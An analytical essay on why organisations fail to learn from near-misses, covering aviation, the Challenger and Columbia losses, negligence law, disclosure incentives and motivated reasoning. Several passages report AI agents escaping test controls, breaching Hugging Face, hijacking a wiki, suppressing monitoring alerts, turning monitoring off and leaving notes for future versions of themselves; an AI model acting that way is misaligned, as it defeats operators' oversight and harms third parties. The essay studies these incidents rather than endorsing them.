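*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between careful and careless airlines would not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

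According to Georgetown University, Madsen said an airline learns from a near-miss if the event fits a category it already recognises and it knows that events in that category have caused accidents.

In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach that pilots called a "slam dunk". It ran off the end of the runway, broke through a metal fence more than four metres high, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The approach had worked before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Nobody had reason to report the earlier landings as near-misses, because they seemed normal.

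The study cannot rule out, for example, that some airlines became more safety-conscious and therefore both reported more near-misses and had fewer accidents. Comparing each airline with itself over time does not rule this out either. But such a change would not easily explain the contrast between obvious and unobvious dangers, which also fits the experiments.

This is a bad sign for AI developers. The aviation industry had most of a century of accidents from which to learn which close calls to take seriously, and it still missed the unfamiliar ones. Very few kinds of AI failure have a history of serious accidents, so most AI near-misses would not meet Madsen's second condition.

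### How NASA came to accept damage

Two space shuttles were lost to problems that had appeared on earlier flights without killing anyone. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the first loss, that of *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called the process that led to the accident the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something their own standards had ruled out. She also describes it in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006).

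Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The design specifications allowed no erosion of the rings, but some occurred on the second shuttle flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the joint could survive worse, and accepted the erosion. From then on, they compared each eroded ring with those that had already flown safely instead of with the original specification. When a shuttle returned safely with worse erosion, they counted that flight as evidence of safety too and raised the limit of acceptable erosion.

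The pattern of erosion made it easy for engineers to find near-misses reassuring. A shuttle flight with O-ring erosion was often followed by flights with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When erosion became frequent, it looked like proof that the joint was behaving as predicted. The worst case, in January 1985, looked like a one-off. The shuttle launched after three nights of unprecedented cold, and hot gas eroded the main ring and reached the backup. Engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but they did not treat the work as urgent because the backup was undamaged and they thought such cold was unlikely to return.

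Meanwhile NASA lowered the joint's official risk rating, and in the month before *Challenger*'s last launch it closed the problem in its reporting system. The day before the launch, engineers raised concerns about the cold weather at the launch site but had no test data on cold to support them, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

The people Vaughan describes followed the procedures and hid no danger, and following the procedures made them confident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated *Challenger*, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the second shuttle loss, disagreed in its *Report Volume I* (2003) because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal. The Board is probably right about what most of the managers believed, though it acknowledges that some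 engineers dissented in the months before the accident. Feynman's comparison is still accurate about the evidence, since surviving one turn is a poor reason to feel safer about the next.

Money and schedules influenced which problems NASA analyzed thoroughly. The agency had promised more flights than its budget could comfortably support. It grounded the shuttle for faults that could plainly destroy it, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous ones. Managers therefore had a reason to prefer reassuring interpretations of ambiguous faults, though this does not establish that the incentive changed what they believed.

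In February 2003 *Columbia* broke apart on its way home, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Foam had been falling off the fuel tank for years, against the design requirements, and NASA had accepted it flight by flight. Pieces had come off the left bipod ramp on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002 a large piece from the same area damaged one of the boosters. Managers gave that event a lower status than earlier ones and twice postponed the deadline for fixing the problem, the second time until after *Columbia*'s flight.

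The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the events leading to the two accidents had followed the same path, and that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the first. NASA had made many of the changes that the *Challenger* commission recommended, but later management decisions undid them. The cases also differed in that engineers had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the beginning, so they treated foam strikes as a maintenance issue. The Board also found no trail of worried memos about the foam like the one that had accumulated before *Challenger*.

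Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents, so the chapter isn't an independent test of her theory. But the relaxed classifications and postponed deadlines are in NASA's own records, so that evidence doesn't depend much on her theory.

The Board also noted that the shuttle was really an experimental vehicle and that engineers expected many anomalies on every mission, so one more did not stand out. Similarly, suspicious activity during a hacking test may not have stood out to the OpenAI staff who let the test continue in June 2026.

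### Harmless anomalies and where to set the threshold

Vaughan and the Board examined O-rings and foam because those problems ended in disaster. Every mission had other anomalies that never hurt anyone, and a manager who grounded the shuttle for each one would never have flown it. The political scientist Todd La Porte argues in *NASA Cultures* that NASA also fails if the shuttle never launches.

Ordinary companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Tony Gower-Jones, who spent decades managing safety in oil, gas and rail, told New Energy World that an organisation of 3,000 people might collect 2,000 to 10,000 near-miss reports a year. Most of them, such as a report of someone entering a work area without the right protective equipment, have little value on their own. Robert Frosch, a former head of NASA, opened his letter to the National Academy of Engineering, *Notes toward a Theory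 of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*, with the old rhyme in which a lost horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a kingdom, but horseshoe nails are often lost and rarely cause a disaster.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell dangerous anomalies from harmless ones and the amount of evidence they demand before acting. If they demand less evidence, they miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, and reducing both errors at once requires better information.

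The evidence needed to justify a response depends on the costs. If a response costs *c* and would avert a loss *L* when the anomaly is dangerous, responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above *c/L*. If stopping a test for a week costs a company $500,000 and would avert a $100 million accident, the threshold is 0.5%. A company that stopped a hundred times and was right once would have spent $50 million to save $100 million, although its staff would remember 99 false alarms.

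The objection holds against stopping for every report. At the same prices, stopping for each of 5,000 reports would cost $2.5 billion and would pay only if at least 25 of them would otherwise lead to an accident. But a company can also check a report without stopping. If a basic check costs $2,000, checking all 5,000 reports costs $10 million, and averting one accident saves ten times that. Checks miss things, and staff who handle thousands of false alarms get careless, so the true return would be lower. Even so, the threshold for checking should be far below the threshold for stopping.

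NASA is easier to criticise for failing to investigate foam strikes than for continuing to fly. Grounding the fleet would have been expensive, and managers could defend not doing it, given what they believed. But it would have been cheap to test what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing and to improve the poor camera images of strikes during launch, and NASA did neither. When investigators fired foam at a wing panel after the accident, it punched a large hole.

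Checks that take little effort also help because weak warnings add up. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a part has a fatal flaw, and each incident is twice as likely if the flaw exists. One incident raises the chance to about 2%, which a busy manager could reasonably ignore. Five independent incidents raise it to about 24%. A manager who judges each incident separately, starting again from 1% each time, will ignore all five. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA examined foam strikes and O-ring damage one at a time, and each decision seemed correct.

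All of this requires some estimate of how often anomalies are dangerous. Airlines can base theirs on decades of records, but AI developers mostly can't, so two careful people may set very different thresholds for the same alert. A very large possible loss makes this worse because it pushes *c/L* towards zero. Almost any anomaly would then justify a stop, and the decision depends entirely on a probability that nobody knows well.

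The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that stops a test pays the whole cost of stopping, but an accident may mostly hurt other people. If the company expects to bear only $10 million of the $100 million loss, its threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%. Stopping for an anomaly with a 2% chance of being dangerous would then be worthwhile for the public but not for the company.

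## Why it is costly to admit that a failure was foreseeable

A company that expects to bear only a tenth of the loss from an accident will ignore warnings that the public would want it to act on. Negligence law is supposed to correct this by making the company pay for the harm it carelessly does to others. But a court will make it pay only if the harm was foreseeable. The best evidence of that is usually in the company's own files, so the company is easier to sue when its staff write candidly about what they knew.

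### Foreseeability in a negligence case

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused their loss. Foreseeability matters to all three, but warnings matter most for breach.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for breach of the duty of care in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. A defendant has a duty to take a precaution when its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. An engineer makes the same comparison when deciding whether an anomaly justifies a stop, except that in the legal test *L* includes other people's losses.

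Suppose that pausing a hacking test for two weeks would cost a developer $2 million, and that an escape by its AI agents would cost other companies $100 million. The developer argues that the probability of an escape looked very low, perhaps 0.5%. On that estimate, *PL* is $500,000, less than the cost of pausing, so there was no breach. The plaintiff's lawyer then produces an internal alert showing that agents had already tried to get out. A careful person who had read it might have put the probability at 5%. That makes *PL* $5 million, more than the cost of pausing, so the developer should have paused. The alert changes only the probability that the developer should have had in mind.

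A company can be held liable even if it didn't know about a risk or its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court found against the owner of two tugs that had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tug owners supplied them. But without a memo showing that the company knew of the risk, a plaintiff needs experts and argument to prove that a careful company would have discovered it.

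A defendant's knowledge of a danger can also increase the damages. In California, one way to win punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, is to prove a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a boy had suffered terrible burns when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Jurors learned that Ford's own crash tests had shown the weakness and that a fix would have been cheap. They awarded about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The case also shows a benefit of lawsuits, since Ford had no plans to publish those tests.

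### What hindsight does to a written warning

Jurors consider a warning after they know what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated its probability.

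Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects a legal judgment. Some participants decided, in an imaginary hearing, whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% said yes. Others saw the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution. An instruction designed to counter hindsight, given to a third group, made no significant difference.

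These were individual verdicts given on paper, without jury deliberation or a good defence lawyer. But experience as a judge doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) found it among 167 federal magistrate judges.

The bias makes written warnings especially risky for a large company. Its staff write many of them, and most describe problems that never happen. After an accident, the plaintiff's lawyer shows the jury the one that predicted it. The company could present the others to show how little such a warning usually meant, but then it would look as if it had ignored them all.

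A careful risk estimate may be the most damaging document for its author after a failure. An engineer who writes "about a 1% chance that the agents get out, and I recommend going ahead" may be making a sensible decision. If the agents do get out, the same sentence looks like an admission that she knew the risk and did not care. Even an engineer who objected in writing may expect her managers to resent a memo that could ruin her employer.

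Plaintiffs already use candid remarks about OpenAI as evidence against the company. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's deteriorating mental state, quotes a warning from the company's safety researchers that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". It also quotes the reply from the chief executive, Sam Altman, that there was a lot more to do and that the company would do it. The complaint cites the exchange as proof that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. The *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) of another user, Allan Brooks, calls the harm to him the "foreseeable consequence" of a decision to cut safety testing short.

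### A model of the decision to speak

Suppose a firm's AI system has caused an accident and the firm faces damages of $500 million. If it says nothing, the chance that it will have to pay is 20%. If it opens an inquiry and publishes what its staff knew beforehand, the chance rises to 50%. Disclosure therefore raises the firm's expected cost by (50% − 20%) × $500 million, or $150 million.

An open inquiry would be worth $60 million to the firm, through fewer accidents and more trust from its customers, and $400 million to other developers and the people who depend on them. The firm stays silent because the inquiry would also cost it $150 million.

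Society loses $460 million worth of safety as a result. The $150 million would have gone from the firm to the victims, so it is not a loss to society in the same way.

Now suppose that nobody can use the report in court. Some risk remains because lawyers can learn from a published report where to look, so the chance of paying rises from 0.2 to 0.22. Speaking costs the firm an expected $10 million, and it speaks. The victims' expected compensation is $110 million, compared with $100 million if the firm had stayed silent. It would have been much higher with an admission they could use in court, but the firm would not have made one.

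The weak point in this argument for protection is the assumption that the victims' lawyers have only a 0.2 chance of finding the evidence themselves. If they would probably have found it, a rule that keeps it out of court deprives the victims of evidence they could have used. The rule also reduces what the firm pays for accidents, which weakens its reason to prevent them.

In general, the firm speaks when the inquiry is worth more to it than the damages multiplied by how much speaking raises its chance of paying them. Without protection, this firm would speak only if damages were under $200 million, so firms have the most reason to keep quiet about the worst accidents.

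A near-miss should be much easier to admit because nobody needs compensation. The admission can still hurt the firm later by proving that it had notice of the danger. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance of a later accident with $500 million in damages, the admission has an expected cost of $15 million, well under the $60 million it gains. Anthropic's behaviour fits this reasoning. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that in October 2026 the company reported that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during testing, none of which the department processed.

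### Quiet repairs and unwritten inquiries

The model assumes that the firm has to speak to get its $60 million, but a firm could get much of that by quietly finding and fixing the fault. If a quiet repair is worth $45 million, speaking adds $15 million, just enough to justify the $10 million cost of a legally protected report. If the repair is worth $55 million, speaking adds only $5 million, so the firm stays silent even with protection. A silent firm may therefore have learned, while other developers with the same fault have not.

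Even a quiet repair requires someone to find out what went wrong, which usually produces documents. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. If a written internal inquiry raises the firm's chance of paying $500 million from 0.2 to 0.35, its expected cost is $75 million, more than the $45 million the repair is worth. A firm that expects this may have a manager fix the obvious fault after a phone call and never establish the cause.

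For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who work in data breach response. They found that lawyers, worried about what a court might later see, often told the technical investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a report at all. The breached firm then pays for an investigation that gives its engineers little they can use.

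The incentive to deny foreseeability can affect what developers do before an accident. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, so whether anyone foresees it depends mostly on how hard the developer looks. Yet developers currently have the least incentive to look, because test results would establish what they knew. Nothing shows that OpenAI left its monitors off during the July tests to avoid knowing what its models were doing, but a company with that motive would have done the same.

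Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour is unpredictable and let developers rebut this by publishing analyses of how their systems behave and by allowing independent tests. A developer that had not studied its system's behaviour would then begin the case at a disadvantage. But somebody still has to decide how much testing is enough, and developers know the most about that.

### Legal shelters and their gaps

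American law offers some protection to companies that learn from failures. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. Without this rule, a company might leave a dangerous machine unrepaired because fixing it could look like an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

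The rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault usually doesn't cover the analysis behind them. Several federal appeals courts have admitted a company's own investigation into an accident while excluding evidence of the changes it led to. A company therefore takes less legal risk by making a change than by explaining in writing why the change was necessary.

Rule 407 also doesn't protect a company that makes a repair after a near-miss and then has an accident, because it covers only measures taken after the harm. OpenAI's staff, for example, rebuilt their compromised shared system days before the breach of Hugging Face. In a lawsuit about the breach, a plaintiff could use that repair as evidence of what the staff already knew.

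Companies can also ask lawyers to run the investigation. Attorney-client privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers so the lawyers can advise the company, and a related doctrine protects documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. But the Supreme Court said in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so an engineer who told a lawyer about an alert can still be asked under oath what she knew about it.

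Sharing an investigation's results widely weakens their legal protection from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had formally commissioned the report, but the bank had sent it to about fifty employees and four regulators, and the court concluded that it would have wanted much the same report without a lawsuit. A company that wants its investigation to stay private therefore has a reason to keep it from employees who could learn from it.

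Some lawyers have argued for a "self-critical analysis" privilege that would protect an organisation's honest review of its own mistakes from disclosure in lawsuits. A federal court in Washington recognised something like it in 1970, for meetings at which hospital staff reviewed patients' care. Other courts have mostly refused to extend it. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California declined to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to hold them. A California state appeals court rejected the privilege altogether in 1996. Legislatures have given stronger protection to some medical and aviation reports.

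Even calling an incident a "near-miss" now carries some legal risk. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control near-miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of agents crossing their operators' controls. An engineer who reports a control near-miss may therefore be stating in writing that something worse was reasonably foreseeable. Hoefer notes that a candid report is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

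### Whether silence gives a company away

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt that firms can profit from silence. Grossman and Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that people should assume a silent seller has something to hide, and that this forces nearly every seller to speak.

Suppose five developers have each had a public accident, and their files contain zero, one, two, three and four earlier warnings. If outsiders assume that a silent developer had the average of two, the developers with zero and one will publish their files to look better. The average among those still silent is then three, so the developer with two publishes as well. That raises the average to three and a half, and the developer with three publishes. Only the developer with four is still silent, so outsiders can infer that it had four warnings.

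The argument depends on outsiders knowing that there is something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that it fails when they are unsure. Suppose that 30% of AI developers have had a serious near-miss this year. If all of them stay silent, outsiders should assign each developer a 30% probability of having had one. A developer that discloses a near-miss raises its own probability to 100%. Developers that had none would like to distinguish themselves, but they can't easily prove that nothing happened.

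The argument also depends on disclosure carrying no legal risk. A developer that received three warnings improves its reputation by publishing them, but it also gives plaintiffs three documents to use as evidence. If it stays silent, the suspicion that it was warned may hurt it, but plaintiffs cannot use that suspicion as evidence.

OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern fairly well. It quickly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which was already public, but was slow to disclose the hijacking of the German wiki, which few people knew to ask about. Such silence is usually legal. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that no federal law generally requires a developer to publish alarming behaviour found in testing that has not yet caused concrete harm.

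Companies also often stay silent about incidents that are already public. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's official filings to investors over the following twelve months. Only 4 of the 307 incidents appeared as specific events. For another 3, the filings mentioned a direct legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without identifying the incident.

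Most of the other filings discussed AI risk only in general terms. General AI-risk language accompanied 278 of the incidents, but it matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 cases. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. A company can warn investors that its AI "could" cause harm without admitting any harm it has already caused.

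Specific disclosures were rare and tended to follow a large loss or a formal legal process. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car business. The severity of the harm made no detectable difference to disclosure, but with only seven disclosures, the study could have missed a difference.

None of this shows that the companies broke the law. They have to report what would matter to a reasonable investor, and an embarrassing chatbot answer will rarely matter to investors in Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The study left out private companies and incidents that never became public, so it cannot show how much companies hide.

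An investor can learn little from a company's silence about AI incidents. About 98% of companies with a publicised incident say nothing substantive about it in their filings, and practically all companies without one are silent too. An investor who thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has had an incident should therefore lower that estimate only to about 29.5% after a silent filing.

### The cost to OpenAI so far

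The fifteen state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August also formally demanded that it preserve every record of the breach. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the demand covered any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself". After such a demand, a court can impose penalties for deleting a relevant message, and employees who write a new one know that a prosecutor may read it.

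*OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 August that Alabama was investigating whether OpenAI had broken state consumer-protection law. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. According to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball), the subpoena came a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

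California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state wants financial penalties, changes to how the company operates, and any profits from the practices it calls risky.

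What OpenAI knew is central to the case. Bonta argues that the company misled consumers about safety and created a public nuisance, and *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses it of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. In a similar case in 2017, a California appeals court upheld a public-nuisance ruling against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing the danger.

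OpenAI's own publications have become part of the evidence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. He also cites its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also points to its published reports, as proof that it has been transparent.

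It is hard to say how much of this trouble came from OpenAI's candour. The fifteen states made their demand three weeks before the company published its technical report, and Alabama also issued its subpoena before the report, so they were responding to the breach itself. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. If it had published less, he would have had fewer admissions to quote but a stronger case for that accusation.

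Investigations like these can even reduce the cost of candour, because a company gains less by keeping quiet about files that a state can compel it to hand over. In the model, if a subpoena raises the silent firm's chance of paying from 0.2 to 0.4 and an admission still raises it to 0.5, speaking costs only $50 million. That is less than the $60 million the firm gains by speaking, so it speaks. OpenAI had promised its 26 August report a month before Alabama's subpoena, so this effect can't fully explain the report, but it may have influenced how much the company was willing to include.

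An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that California had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The statement may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the breach.

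## How people come to believe their own excuses

Many people who say "nobody could have seen this coming" believe it, including some who received the warnings. They are not knowingly hiding something, as a firm does when it keeps quiet to avoid paying damages.

Suppose a manager overrules an engineer's written objection to a test, the test goes wrong, and the manager tells reporters that nobody could have foreseen it. Reporters can't tell from his statement whether he remembers the objection clearly and hopes nobody finds it, or remembers it as one vague complaint among dozens from someone who complained about everything.

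Lying managers and sincere ones need different remedies, though. If a regulator promises not to punish an honest account, or threatens a heavy penalty for a false one, a lying manager has a reason to mention the objection. A sincere manager will gladly accept the same terms and repeat what he told the reporters. To correct him, somebody has to show him the dated objection and ask a person with no stake in the matter how clear it was.

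### Believing what one can justify

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people can do this only if they find a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for one, and what they want affects which events and rules for weighing evidence come to mind. Their conclusion feels objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different conclusion.

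In one set of experiments that Kunda describes, researchers led some participants to think that extraverts do better in life and others to think that introverts do. Participants who thought introversion was desirable recalled more times they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. But the wish to have a trait changed people's opinions of themselves only within limits. When the researchers ran a similar experiment with known extraverts and introverts, the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to admire.

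Kunda also reviews research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. By the 1980s, researchers had concluded that people feel it only after freely choosing an action with foreseeable bad consequences. Foreseeability therefore matters to a person's conscience as well as to a court. A manager who decides that the harm was unforeseeable, or that he had no real choice, can stop feeling uncomfortable.

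If Kunda is right, excuses should be more common where the evidence is ambiguous. The OpenAI responders who let a hacking test continue on 27 June would have found the same behaviour much harder to explain away during a translation test, though nobody outside the company can say whether they wanted the hacking test to continue.

### Experts whose forecasts failed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock could study how people explain failed predictions because he had the predictions in writing. From the late 1980s he asked specialists in world politics how likely various outcomes were, such as the survival of Communist rule in the Soviet Union or the break-up of Canada. He also asked how likely each outcome would be if their understanding of the situation was right, and if it was wrong. Once the outcomes were known, he asked them to explain what had happened and say how confident they now were.

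Tetlock reported in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), a 1999 paper and a 2005 book that specialists whose forecasts had failed often said they had been almost right. Those who had expected Communist hardliners to keep control in Moscow, for example, could point to the coup of August 1991, which briefly removed Mikhail Gorbachev from power. Others said they were wrong only about timing, and that Canada, for example, would still break up one day. Some blamed an outside shock that no theory of politics could cover, or said they had made the right mistake, since they considered it safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one.

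Any of these defences can be true. In 1995, for example, Quebec's separatists came within about one percentage point of winning their referendum. But specialists whose forecasts had succeeded found such arguments less convincing, even though their own success could also have been due to luck or timing.

Tetlock (1998) found that specialists rejected claims that history had nearly gone differently when the claims contradicted their theories, and accepted them when they helped defend a forecast. The tendency was strongest among those who liked simple explanations and quick conclusions. Calling something a near-miss is also a claim that events nearly went differently, so the people most committed to the view that a system is safe may be the least willing to accept that it almost failed.

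Tetlock also measured how much the specialists changed their minds. Suppose an expert is 70% sure of her theory and gives an outcome a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If the outcome occurs, by Bayes' rule her confidence should fall to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, surprised "foxes", who draw on many ideas, made about 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, made 19%. A typical fox would end up at about 55% and a typical hedgehog at 65%. In some exercises the hedgehogs became more confident when they should have become less confident.

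Collins adds that many experts remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Experts who misremember a bad forecast as a fairly good one don't need an excuse for it.

### Whether this is bias or a different starting point

Critics of this research have argued since the 1970s that people may reach flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believe. For example, a surgeon whose patients nearly always survive has good reason to suspect that a death had an unusual cause, even if she is not vain.

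Two people can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still disagree. Suppose again that a close call is ten times as likely in a fragile system as in a sound one. An engineer who began 60% sure that the system was fragile should end at 94%, while a product manager who began at 5% should end at about 34%. The engineer may think the manager is in denial, but he has given the evidence as much weight as she has. His 5% may come from years of watching the system work or from earlier wishful thinking, and checking his arithmetic won't reveal which.

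Experimenters assign motives at random so that prior beliefs are about the same in each group. But the instruction that creates the motive can also carry information. A student with good grades who learns that introverts get good grades can sensibly infer that she is more introverted than she thought.

The dissonance experiments are harder to explain without motives. Kunda reports that people who had argued for something they disagreed with shifted their attitudes only if they felt unpleasantly aroused and couldn't attribute the feeling to something else. If they were just drawing a logical inference, they would not need to feel bad first.

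Tetlock's method avoids much of the problem because the experts had said in advance what each outcome would mean. They might still have learned something afterwards that legitimately changed its meaning, such as how close the Moscow coup came to succeeding, so it is hard to show that any single expert was biased. Bias becomes a more plausible explanation when experts whose forecasts failed keep finding reasons to reinterpret the outcome and those whose forecasts succeeded don't.

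AI developers could copy this with little effort. Before a test, staff could write down which results would change their minds and by how much. They could still depart from what they wrote, but they would have to explain why.

### Learning from one's own failures and from other people's

If people make excuses to protect their self-image, they should learn more easily from other people's failures than from their own. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) tested this on 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were doing bypass operations on a beating heart, then a new technique. The data covered 6,516 operations over ten years. About 3% of the patients died in hospital, which KC and colleagues counted as failures.

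They estimated how a surgeon's earlier results affected the next patient's odds of dying, allowing for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date. Each earlier success lowered the odds by about 0.7%, and each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients raised them by about 19%. Each earlier death among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital lowered the odds by about 3.5%, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Deaths at other hospitals had no detectable effect.

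Surgeons with more past successes coped better with their failures. By the study's estimates, a surgeon would need about 275 successful operations before another patient's death no longer worsened their later results, but the average surgeon in the data performed only about 92.

KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons blamed their own patients' deaths on circumstances and the deaths of their colleagues' patients on the colleagues' conduct, but they had no data on what surgeons thought. A surgeon who took on sicker patients over time could produce the same pattern if the records missed how sick they were. KC and colleagues found no link between earlier deaths among a surgeon's patients and the recorded risks of later patients, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

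Distress is another possible explanation. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, also found that heart surgeons did worse after recent failures, but the decline was smaller when they worked with a familiar team. Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, studied more than 300 surgeons in California and found that they learned from their own failures up to a point, then stopped. The Massachusetts result may therefore be too pessimistic.

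Harvard later investigated Francesca Gino, a co-author of the surgeon study, over other work. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that the university asked for four of her articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering, and that she denies wrongdoing. The surgeon study is not one of the four.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach ran five experiments, with 1,674 participants in total, for *Not Learning From Failure* (2019). Participants guessed between two possible answers, so hearing "wrong" revealed the right answer as surely as hearing "right". On a later test, telemarketers scored 62% if they had heard that they guessed right and 48% if they had heard that they guessed wrong, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked. When the task was to learn the meanings of invented symbols, the scores were 80% and 59%. Random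 guessing would give 50%. People who watched somebody else guess learned as much from that person's failures as from their successes.

Other researchers have replicated the basic result and found limits to it. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated the symbol task with 520 people and again found a large gap. The gap disappeared when they described the same payments as money lost for each wrong answer instead of money earned for each right one. It also shrank when they showed participants the correct answer, though not by a statistically reliable amount. *Learning from failure* (2024) replicated the gap in six further experiments with 1,306 people, but found no sign of it when a short lesson followed the feedback. This is encouraging, since real accidents usually involve losses and often lead to some instruction.

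The cause of the gap is still disputed. In the symbol task, the test reversed the original question. Someone who ignored the feedback and stuck to their original guess would get the test question right only if that guess had been right. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that this could produce the gap even if both groups learned equally.

The symbol scores fit that argument. Suppose 39% of people in each group learned the answer, and two-thirds of the rest repeated their first guess. The scores would be 39% + 41% = 80% after success and 39% + 20% = 59% after failure, as reported. The comparison with other people's failures doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who only watched had no guess of their own to repeat. *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"*, a published response to the commentary, argues that people in the original task had no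 reason to keep their first guess once they had new information.

A separate finding matters more for other companies that could learn from an accident. In *Hidden failures*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) studied samples totalling 1,238 people. Even without lawyers telling them to keep quiet, participants were reluctant to share their failures, including when the failures contained more useful information than the successes.

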